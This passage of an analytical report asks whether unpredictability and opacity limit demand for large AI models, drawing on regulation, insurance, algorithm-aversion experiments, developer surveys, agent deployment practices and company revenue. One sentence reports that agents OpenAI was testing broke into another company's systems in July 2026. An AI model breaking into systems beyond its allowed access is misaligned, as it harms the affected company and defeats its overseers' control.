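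The Act does place extra duties on the developers of some large models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer of such a model must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties raise the cost of very large training runs, but they depend on training compute, not on model size or on whether anybody can explain the model's answers.

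### Bank supervisors and insurers

In 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk. They asked banks to keep a list of their models, have independent staff challenge them, check whether their design was sound, and compare their predictions with outcomes. If a supplier kept a model's details secret, they expected banks to rely more on testing how its output responds to changed inputs and on comparing it with other models.

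This approach requires records, tests and human review, and it accepts testing as a partial substitute for access to the model's internals. A bank will still have incomplete records if it buys from a developer that scored no points for basic model information. If a supplier replaces its model without notice, the bank's earlier tests also become less relevant. Both problems favour suppliers that disclose more and keep old versions available, and a developer of very large models can do this as well as any other.

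Insurers can refuse to cover risks they do not understand. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. One underwriter told the newspaper that the models' outputs were "too much of a black box". AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions at that time.

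An insurance exclusion for AI leaves the firm free to use AI but makes it bear the losses, which can change its choice of model. In the earlier refund example, Agent A cost $250 per 1,000 requests, and the larger model made 20 errors over the same number. If each error costs $20 and insurance pays half, the larger model costs the airline $200 and is the better choice. If the insurer excludes these errors, the airline pays the full $400, so Agent A is better.

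The exclusions give firms a reason to want predictable errors, so they favour smaller models only if those models are more predictable. A larger model would do as well as Agent A if its errors were as easy to locate, and the exclusions would also count against a small model with scattered errors.

### Simpler methods instead of smaller language models

Where the law requires accurate reasons, the main alternative to a large language model is usually a scoring formula with a few dozen numbers. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued for using such interpretable methods in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Sarkar gives medical examples, including a simple scoring system that screens for sleep apnoea. He doubts that interpretable methods can replace complex models everywhere, and they cannot replace a program that reads letters and writes replies.

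A lender that must give reasons for its decisions gains little by switching from a model with a trillion parameters to one with a billion. The smaller model still has too many parameters to list in a letter to an applicant, and its written reasons may be just as incomplete. It costs less to test, and interpretability tools might work better on it, but the lender's duty to give reasons is the same. Opacity falls much more when the lender switches to a formula that people can read in full.

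The lender can also keep buying large models. It can use one to extract income and missed payments from bank statements, have a clerk confirm the figures, and leave the decision to the scoring formula. The formula then supplies the reasons for the letter, and a more accurate model still saves the clerk time. The developer still earns revenue from the extraction, but none from deciding applications.

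Sarkar expects opacity to matter less to most other buyers, because most work has low stakes and explanations cost money to produce and take time to read. He predicted in 2022 that customers would generally choose a cheaper or better model over a more explainable one. He based that judgement on the history of technology rather than on measurements, and experiments on how people react when an explanation is missing could test it.

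## How people react to errors and to missing explanations

The second step of the ceiling argument is that people avoid systems they cannot predict or understand. Sarkar instead expected buyers to usually put performance ahead of explanation. Psychologists have tested both ideas by having people bet money on an algorithm, take its advice or vote on its use. Most of these experiments used simple forecasting formulas and predate chatbots, but a few recent ones used generative AI.

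### Bids for a tool that fails

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much errors lower the price people will pay for an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 American adults saw ten attempts by the tool, including one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

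Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time and cares only about average winnings should bid 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45.

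| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value if the tool keeps failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

As failures rose from one to five, the tool's value fell by 44% but bids fell by only 22%, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Participants reacted less to the extra errors than a buyer who bid in proportion to the tool's value would have. They also bid well below what the most accurate tool was worth, perhaps because they had to write the instructions themselves and doubted that they could.

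The team had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would deter people more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.16). Easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid $0.09 less after five easy failures than people who did so often. Surprising errors may therefore deter newcomers more than experienced users.

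Both patterns of failure were easy to learn, like Agent A's trouble with foreign currency. Anthis and colleagues expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors are random or follow a hidden pattern, like Agent B's, but they have not tested this. They also offered each participant only one tool. Their results suggest that people would pay more for a larger model with fewer errors, unless its remaining errors were much harder to predict.

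In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. This procedure could test directly for a usability ceiling. If the assistants differed only in size, lower bids for the largest would be evidence of a ceiling.

People's stated preferences may also differ from their behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave.

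### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for the second step. The title refers to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In five studies with 2,367 participants in total, people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's.

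In the first study, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some first saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own results, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose once between the model's forecasts and their own for all ten paid forecasts. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts.

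People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. The table compares people who saw both sets with people who had not seen the model perform. The last column is an upper estimate calculated from the published test statistics.

| Study | Participants | Extra error of the human forecasts | Fall in the share betting on the model |
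|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, own forecasts | 361 | 21% | up to 41 points |
| Business students, another person's forecasts | 354 | 21% | up to 24 points |
| Airline passengers, first study | 410 | 96% | up to 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeat study | 1,036 | 93% | up to 16 points |

In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and the same reluctance appeared under three ways of calculating the bonus. Among people who had seen the model perform better, the fall was statistically significant in three of the four studies in the table. The exception was the first airline study (p = 0.11).

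Aversion was weaker in the airline studies, where the model's error was about half that of people. Those studies also recruited participants online and paid them for only one forecast, so the model's larger lead over people may not explain the weaker aversion. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* tested the effect of error size directly and found that aversion disappeared as the AI errors shown to participants became smaller. That supports the reply that people will accept larger models if they are more accurate.

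Unrealistic expectations may explain part of the aversion. In the repeat airline study, participants ranked American states by passenger numbers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. People who had seen it perform still expected about 15. Seeing it perform also made them too pessimistic about its average error, which they put at about 6 places instead of 4.

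Participants also thought that people learn from mistakes better than models do. That belief was reasonable for a fixed formula, but it is less reasonable for a chatbot whose developer releases a new version every few months.

Participants who abandoned the model in these studies went back to human judgement. But a usability ceiling requires customers to abandon a larger model for a smaller one. Someone who dislikes errors from algorithms has no obvious reason to prefer an algorithm that makes more of them.

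### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often trust an algorithm more than a person. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice of 163 pounds, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

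weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's. Participants also gave more weight to algorithms when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction. The team asked other researchers to forecast the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected participants to be averse to the algorithm.

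The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the algorithm perform usually chose it. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose some of it when they see errors. A developer that sells an error-prone product could therefore win customers easily and then disappoint them, as in Gans's case of managers who trust a flattering benchmark.

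Participants' preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's judgement and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experts may therefore resist AI in their own field more than the general public does.

Other experiments find no general aversion to algorithms or preference for them. In *In Praise of Computation*, people split about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of decisions. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reactions depend on whether a task seems objective or a matter of taste, and on whether the decision goes in the person's favour. It also cites research in which patients resisted medical AI because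 they felt it would overlook what was unique about them.

### The appeal of an exact answer

Some people reject a good algorithm because it is unlikely to be exactly right. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between an exact forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between a forecast that is off by 10 and one that is off by 12.

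People who care less and less about each extra unit of error can prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one. Suppose the steady one is always off by 4, while the erratic one is exactly right half the time and off by 10 otherwise. One simple way to represent how much these people mind an error is to take its square root. The steady forecaster then averages 2 and the erratic one about 1.6, so they prefer the erratic one even though its average error is 5 rather than 4.

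| Measure | Steady forecaster | Erratic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4 | 5 |
| Average square root of error | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Average squared error | 16 | 50 |

The erratic forecaster has the larger average error, but the average square root of its errors is smaller. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people prefer methods whose performance varies more, all else being equal. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a related experiment in which participants paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports a further 16 studies that supported the same account, some of them with money at stake.

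These results count against the claim that unpredictability always repels customers. They also differ from the variation of Gans's model in which large errors do disproportionate harm and customers with high stakes choose the steadier product. That variation is closer to the squared error in the table, which strongly favors the steady forecaster. A participant who gambles on an exact answer risks only a small bonus, while an airline could lose a lawsuit over one bad refund.

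In the same studies, participants were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. No model, however large, can forecast next year's share prices almost perfectly. In *A Cloudy Future* (Association for Psychological Science), Dietvorst and Bharti warn that better technology alone will not persuade people to use algorithms in fields this unpredictable. If they are right, unpredictability limits which tasks people hand over to models. It matters less in software or translation, where a model can often produce a completely correct answer.

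People may also judge an algorithm against a target instead of against the person who would otherwise do the task. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants used their own forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because the researchers had told them that it usually missed their performance goal. A firm could make the same mistake if it demands 99% accuracy from an AI agent but never measures how accurate its clerks are.

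### The effect of a little control

Letting people change an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and were paid for accuracy. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they earned more as a result.

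People still preferred the modifiable algorithm when the researchers allowed only very small changes, so the amount of control hardly mattered. Participants with some control were also more satisfied and more likely to use an algorithm again. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a systematic review that lists a lack of perceived control and false expectations among five main causes of aversion.

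A firm can therefore make staff more willing to use a large model without replacing it with a smaller one. For example, the airline might let its clerks adjust the agent's goodwill payments by up to 10%. A bad adjustment to a $100 payment would cost at most $10, which could be worth paying if clerks then accept the agent's other decisions. But this works only in assisted use, so these studies do not show that people would accept an agent that acts alone.

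### Accuracy against explanation

Showing people how a model works does not necessarily make them rely on it more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The models made the same predictions but used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see the formula.

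Participants who saw a simple formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, and the researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. A formula with eight inputs is far simpler than a language model, so a plain-language explanation might work differently. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people avoid using a model because it is opaque.

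People may want an explanation for reasons other than deciding whether to trust the system. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. In each, 18 members of the public spent five days hearing experts and debating whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made them less accurate. The jurors then voted on three systems in four settings.

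| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors overwhelmingly chose the opaque system because accuracy could save lives and kidneys. One group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, most jurors wanted at least a partial explanation. A rejected applicant could use it to improve, and it could expose bias in the data behind a decision.

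Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not comfortable with fully automating more decisions as the systems improved. At least 18 of those 23 must have voted for the opaque system in the stroke case. General unease about automation was therefore a poor guide to what jurors chose when getting an explanation meant giving up accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues make a similar point about a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, since the physicians were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for it.

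The sample was small, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on recruitment and justice were people who would use the systems. This difference may have influenced the votes. The jurors were also choosing a policy for society, based on invented accuracy levels, rather than spending their own money.

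People who handle individual cases may be more cautious than jurors setting a general policy. In two experiments on medical decisions, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that participants spent longer on advice from an AI than on advice from a person. In the second experiment, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases.

The jurors' votes fit a limit on which tasks people accept opaque AI for much better than a limit on model size. The same people who accepted an opaque system for kidney transplants rejected one for criminal justice. The explainable alternative was also a different kind of program, which followed written rules, rather than a smaller version of the opaque one.

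### From the laboratory to the market

Aversion in an experiment may not predict what customers buy, partly because most participants choose only once. In the first 2015 study, they chose one forecaster for all ten paid forecasts and got no feedback along the way. A customer who pays monthly can reconsider, but one who gives up on a model may fall into Gans's abstention trap and miss the model's later improvements.

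Firms also have better evidence than participants do. A tool that fails 20% of the time has about a 38% chance of failing at most once in ten attempts, so a short demonstration can mislead. The airline could test the same tool on 1,000 old refund requests and estimate its failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

An employer can buy an agent and require staff to use it even if they distrust it, and the developer gets paid either way. But staff who distrust the agent may redo its work or ignore its output, which would make it less valuable to the employer, who might then not renew. The experiments on control suggest that staff would resist a mandate less if they could change the agent's output.

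Competition also makes algorithm aversion expensive for firms. In the 2015 study, the 206 participants would have earned an average of $1.77 from the model's forecasts, compared with $1.09 from their own. A firm that kept giving up that much to avoid an algorithm would fall behind rivals that used one. The pressure is weaker where buyers can't easily judge quality or will pay extra for a human decision.

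Many people make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too much, as Zhou and colleagues' participants did when they accepted wrong answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer when unsure. With access to AI advice, they almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong.

Paying participants for accuracy made them seek and follow the AI's advice less often, and their answers improved. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI. Firms lose money on their own errors, so they may likewise become more careful and still rely on AI too much.

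## What users and firms say they fear and restrict

Survey respondents, unlike participants in the bidding and forecasting experiments, have no money at stake in their answers. Most respondents also already use AI. But surveys reach far more people than the experiments, and they are still useful for finding out what worries people and which tasks they keep away from AI.

### What people name as the obstacle

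The largest of these surveys is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer first asked what they hoped AI would do for them, then whether AI could develop in any way that would go against that vision or their values. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

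Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Unreliability covers invented facts, false citations, and checking that takes so long it defeats the purpose. But people named 2.3 concerns on average, and for many, unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall. Opacity is not among the 13 main categories, though another category, such as governance, may include some mentions of it.

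Across the whole interview, 37% of people described unreliable output as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it. Yet lawyers also reported actual benefits to their decisions more often than people in any other occupation, so bad experiences had not stopped them from using AI.

Anthropic warns that the respondents were active users who found AI valuable enough to keep using. People who had given up on AI because of its errors would mostly be missing from this sample, yet the ceiling argument is about customers who leave. The question was also about how AI might develop, not what stops people from using it today.

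Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide about AI agents in July 2025. Asked directly about obstacles, 31% named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, according to the Fortune article *HBR* (Lichtenberg, 2025). 23% named the quality of the data output, the item closest to unpredictability, and 22% each named unready business processes and limited technical infrastructure. Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato paid for the survey. Both sell infrastructure for such projects, so they benefit from a finding that firms lack it.

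### Use and trust among software developers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The 2026 survey ran from 23 June to 5 August and drew 30,903, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. Stack Overflow recruits respondents through its own site, blog and mailing list, so they are volunteers rather than a random sample of developers.

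The figures for use up to 2025 come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The figures for trust and favourable views up to 2025 come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust the accuracy of the output | View AI favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | – | over 70% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | over 70% |
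| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 60% |
| 2026 | about 83% | not comparable | 62% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of developers using AI rose by 17 percentage points, while the share who trusted its output fell by 10. By 2025, more developers distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it. If distrust kept enough people away to limit growth, use should have stalled or fallen.

The 83% in the last row is everyone except the 17.2% who use no AI tools, a figure from TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. Some of the small rise since 2025 may come from a change in the survey question. Until 2025 the survey asked whether people used AI tools in their development process, but in 2026 it asked which kinds of AI tools or agents they used at work, according to Our World in Data.

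The trust question changed even more. Stack Overflow (2026) asked developers how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their work, and 14,304 answered.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
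| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's surveys can't show whether trust in AI rose or fell between 2025 and 2026. Stack Overflow compares 31% in 2025 with 87% in 2026, but the 2026 figure includes every answer that expresses some trust. Someone who trusts only what they can easily verify is included, and might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025. Counting only the people who trust AI with many tasks gives 23%, which is lower than in 2025.

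Among the developers surveyed, trust in AI depends heavily on whether they can check its output. Nearly half trust output they can easily verify, while one in 15 trusts AI with important decisions. This is roughly the distinction between assisted and autonomous use.

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a poll in which 49% of daily AI users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience may build trust, or people who distrust AI may use it less. If distrust lowers use, it also reduces demand somewhat, because a weekly user probably pays for less than a daily one.

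### Tasks that developers keep back

Developers use AI much more to write code and find bugs than to run live systems. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Part of the gap may exist because fewer developers run live systems. Caution could also explain it, since a colleague can review new code before release, while a mistake on a live system affects customers immediately.

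A survey by Sonar, which sells software for checking code, asked how critical the projects were. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that over 1,100 developers answered, in October 2025. All had used AI at work in the previous year. The Japanese news site @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化* (2026) lists the kinds of project for which they used it:

| Kind of project | Share using AI |
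|---|---|
| Prototypes | 88% |
| Internal software that is not critical | 83% |
| Software for customers | 73% |
| Services the business cannot run without | 58% |

These developers use AI less as the stakes rise, which is consistent with a limit on which tasks they use it for. But more than half use it even on the most critical services, so the limit is only partial.

The same survey found that distrust does not always lead to checking. While 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. Some of them may have skipped checking code they considered unimportant, or relied on later automatic tests. Others may have lacked the time, since 38% found AI-written code harder to review than a colleague's.

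### How firms limit their agents

Of the 603 leaders in the Harvard Business Review survey, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised uses or noncore processes. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own. But Lichtenberg also reports that only 10% had considered agents and decided against them, and 86% expected investment in agents to rise over the next two years.

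For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents what limits they set. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in regular use or in a pilot. The researchers recruited mainly through events at the University of California, Berkeley, an online course and professional networks. Companies including Amazon, Google and IBM supported the research with gifts.

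Sixty practitioners reported how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes. In 68% of their systems, the agent takes at most ten steps, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Teams' reasons for these limits included the difficulty of the problems, the time that longer runs take, and that an agent may plan the same job differently each time.

Only 31 respondents said how they evaluate output, and they could choose several methods. Human review was the most common at 74%, followed by a second model acting as judge (52%) and fixed rules (42%). Even if the sample were random, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. It also includes checks during development, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of firms read every output. Some teams have the judging model score each answer, send those with low scores to experts, and have people review a random sample of the rest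 to look for errors the model missed.

Many teams also fix the structure of the agent's work in advance, as engineers had in 16 of the 20 interviewed cases. One anonymous organisation uses an agent to help clinicians obtain approval from insurers. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. This fixed sequence makes the agent's actions more predictable, but the agent can still misjudge whether a treatment is necessary, so a more accurate model would still be worth having.

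Other teams limit the damage an agent can do. One agent investigates faults and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Some agents work on an isolated copy until their changes pass a set of rules, and others have only the access rights of the employee they are helping. About half of the surveyed agents serve a firm's own staff, who can spot errors before customers see them.

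### What step limits and approvals cost

A step limit takes staff time but reduces wasted work. Suppose a job takes 60 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a failed stretch of work must be rerun from its start. Suppose also that checks catch every error and that each rerun has the same chance of success as the first attempt. The table compares checking after every ten steps with checking once at the end, for this agent and for a better one.

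| Success rate per step | When a person checks | Average steps run | Average checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Every 10 steps | 66 | 6.6 |
| 99% | At the end | 110 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | Every 10 steps | 61 | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | At the end | 64 | 1.1 |

About five extra checks save 43 steps with the weaker agent but only three with the better one, so a firm with the better agent would do well to relax the limit. A firm that now stops its agent every ten steps therefore has a reason to want a better model, which would let it spend less on supervision.

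Approval steps can save money even when nobody can predict the errors, because a firm usually knows which errors would be expensive. Suppose the airline's larger model makes 20 scattered errors in 1,000 refund decisions, and one request in 20 is for more than $500. On average, one of the 20 errors falls on a large refund. If an error costs $10 on a small refund and $1,000 on a large one, the 20 errors cost $1,190. If a clerk reviews the 50 large refunds for $1 each and catches the error, the total falls to $240. The larger model is then slightly cheaper than using Agent A and sending foreign-currency claims to a clerk, which costs $250, even though the larger model's errors are still just as hard to predict.

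### Restricting a model or choosing a smaller one

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed tightly restricted their agents but still chose powerful models. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, and ten named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the best available at the time. Engineers tried the most powerful models they could get and chose based on results. They considered the running costs negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers who would otherwise do the work. The three teams that used open models did so for other reasons, such as the cost of very large workloads or rules against sharing sensitive data.

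Pan and colleagues describe these firms as trading capability for control. The firms gave up the agent's freedom to plan its own work but kept the model. One team used smaller models for simple subtasks, but did so to save money.

Some evidence in the interviews favours the ceiling argument. A newer model can break a workflow that engineers have tuned to the old model's behaviour, so some teams keep both running. More capable models therefore don't always make better agents straight away. But switching to a smaller model could also break the workflow, so the problem comes from switching models rather than from model size, and it probably slows upgrades.

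Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users, so their sample leaves out firms that tried an agent, found it too unpredictable and dropped it. Among practitioners who had compared their agent with other ways of doing the job, 83% preferred the agent, but people who preferred the alternative would rarely have had an agent to report on.

### What stated distrust can predict

People sometimes object to AI for reasons other than its errors. Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, surveyed 1,000 developers in Britain, the United States, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. About 82% regularly used several agents for a task, but according to ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, 44% of those in mid-career would remove AI from their workplace if they could. Many of their worries were about careers and lost chances to learn by writing code, which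 a more predictable model would not address.

People may also use AI without trusting it. Atlassian, which sells project management software, surveyed 1,155 developers and 405 technology leaders in 2026. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that 41% of the developers admitted to sometimes using AI more than they needed to because they felt that others expected it. An employer's enthusiasm can therefore hide distrust among staff for a while, and such pressure may partly explain the rising use in the Stack Overflow surveys.

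What people say about trusting AI is a better guide to which uses they will accept than to whether they will use it at all. Their statements are consistent with their preference for output they can verify and their reluctance to hand over live systems or core processes, but did not predict the rise in developers' use between 2024 and 2025.

None of these survey results compares larger models with smaller ones, so they don't show whether people who distrust "AI tools" would distrust small models even more. Pan and colleagues' interviews come closest, because the engineers had tried several models on their own work before choosing one.

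## What users and firms did after failures

Stated distrust is a poor guide to whether people use AI, so adoption, sales and subscriptions are better evidence. If failures drive customers away, these measures should fall or grow more slowly after a well-known failure. One such failure happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

### How many firms use AI

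Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), an analysis of the answers by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. In health care and social assistance, where errors can injure people, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. However, the Bureau asks about any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only for billing counts as a user.

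Large firms use AI most. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six surveys at a time and found that the share of firms using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October among those with at least 250 employees. The share was 21.1% among firms with five to nine employees.

Longer comparisons are unreliable because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which use by large firms appeared to fall from about 14% to 12%. Reported use has risen steadily since the Bureau broadened the question, but nobody can join the two series to see whether the dip lasted. Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order, which may disrupt the series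 again.

Payment records give higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact share as 55.9% of the customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, which may be why the share is more than twice the Census figure.

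In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who saw any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Firms may be paying for new procedures before they gain from them, or the agents may never pay off. As Benaich notes, McKinsey collected its 1,719 responses between 4 May and 8 June, so they cannot reflect events in July.

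### What customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is privately held, and many of its sales figures come from leaks about its run rate. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) notes that a company can base a run rate on a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

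Two leaks in the summer of 2026 suggested that OpenAI's revenue was growing very fast. In August, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) put the run rate at over $40 billion. Six weeks later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion. Later figures contradict the second leak. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that the run rate had been close to $50 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites one unnamed person for the third-quarter revenue of $10 billion.

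A rough calculation shows which of the two September figures fits that total. In the table, August's revenue is a twelfth of $40 billion, September's is a twelfth of each reported run rate, and July's is the rest of the $10 billion.

| Month in 2026 | Revenue if September ran at $50 billion a year | Revenue if September ran at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| July (the remainder) | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
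| August | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| September | $4.2 billion | $5.8 billion |

OpenAI earned about $2.3 billion a month on average from April to June. The $50 billion figure therefore implies steady growth, while the $70 billion figure implies that revenue fell by almost two-thirds in July and then rose sevenfold in two months. The higher figure might be based on a few busy days, or include sales of which OpenAI keeps only a share.

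Anthropic's figures are more dependable because it filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. The increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

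The two companies' revenue totals are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Their growth rates are safer to compare, and both companies' revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter.

### Demand after the July intrusions

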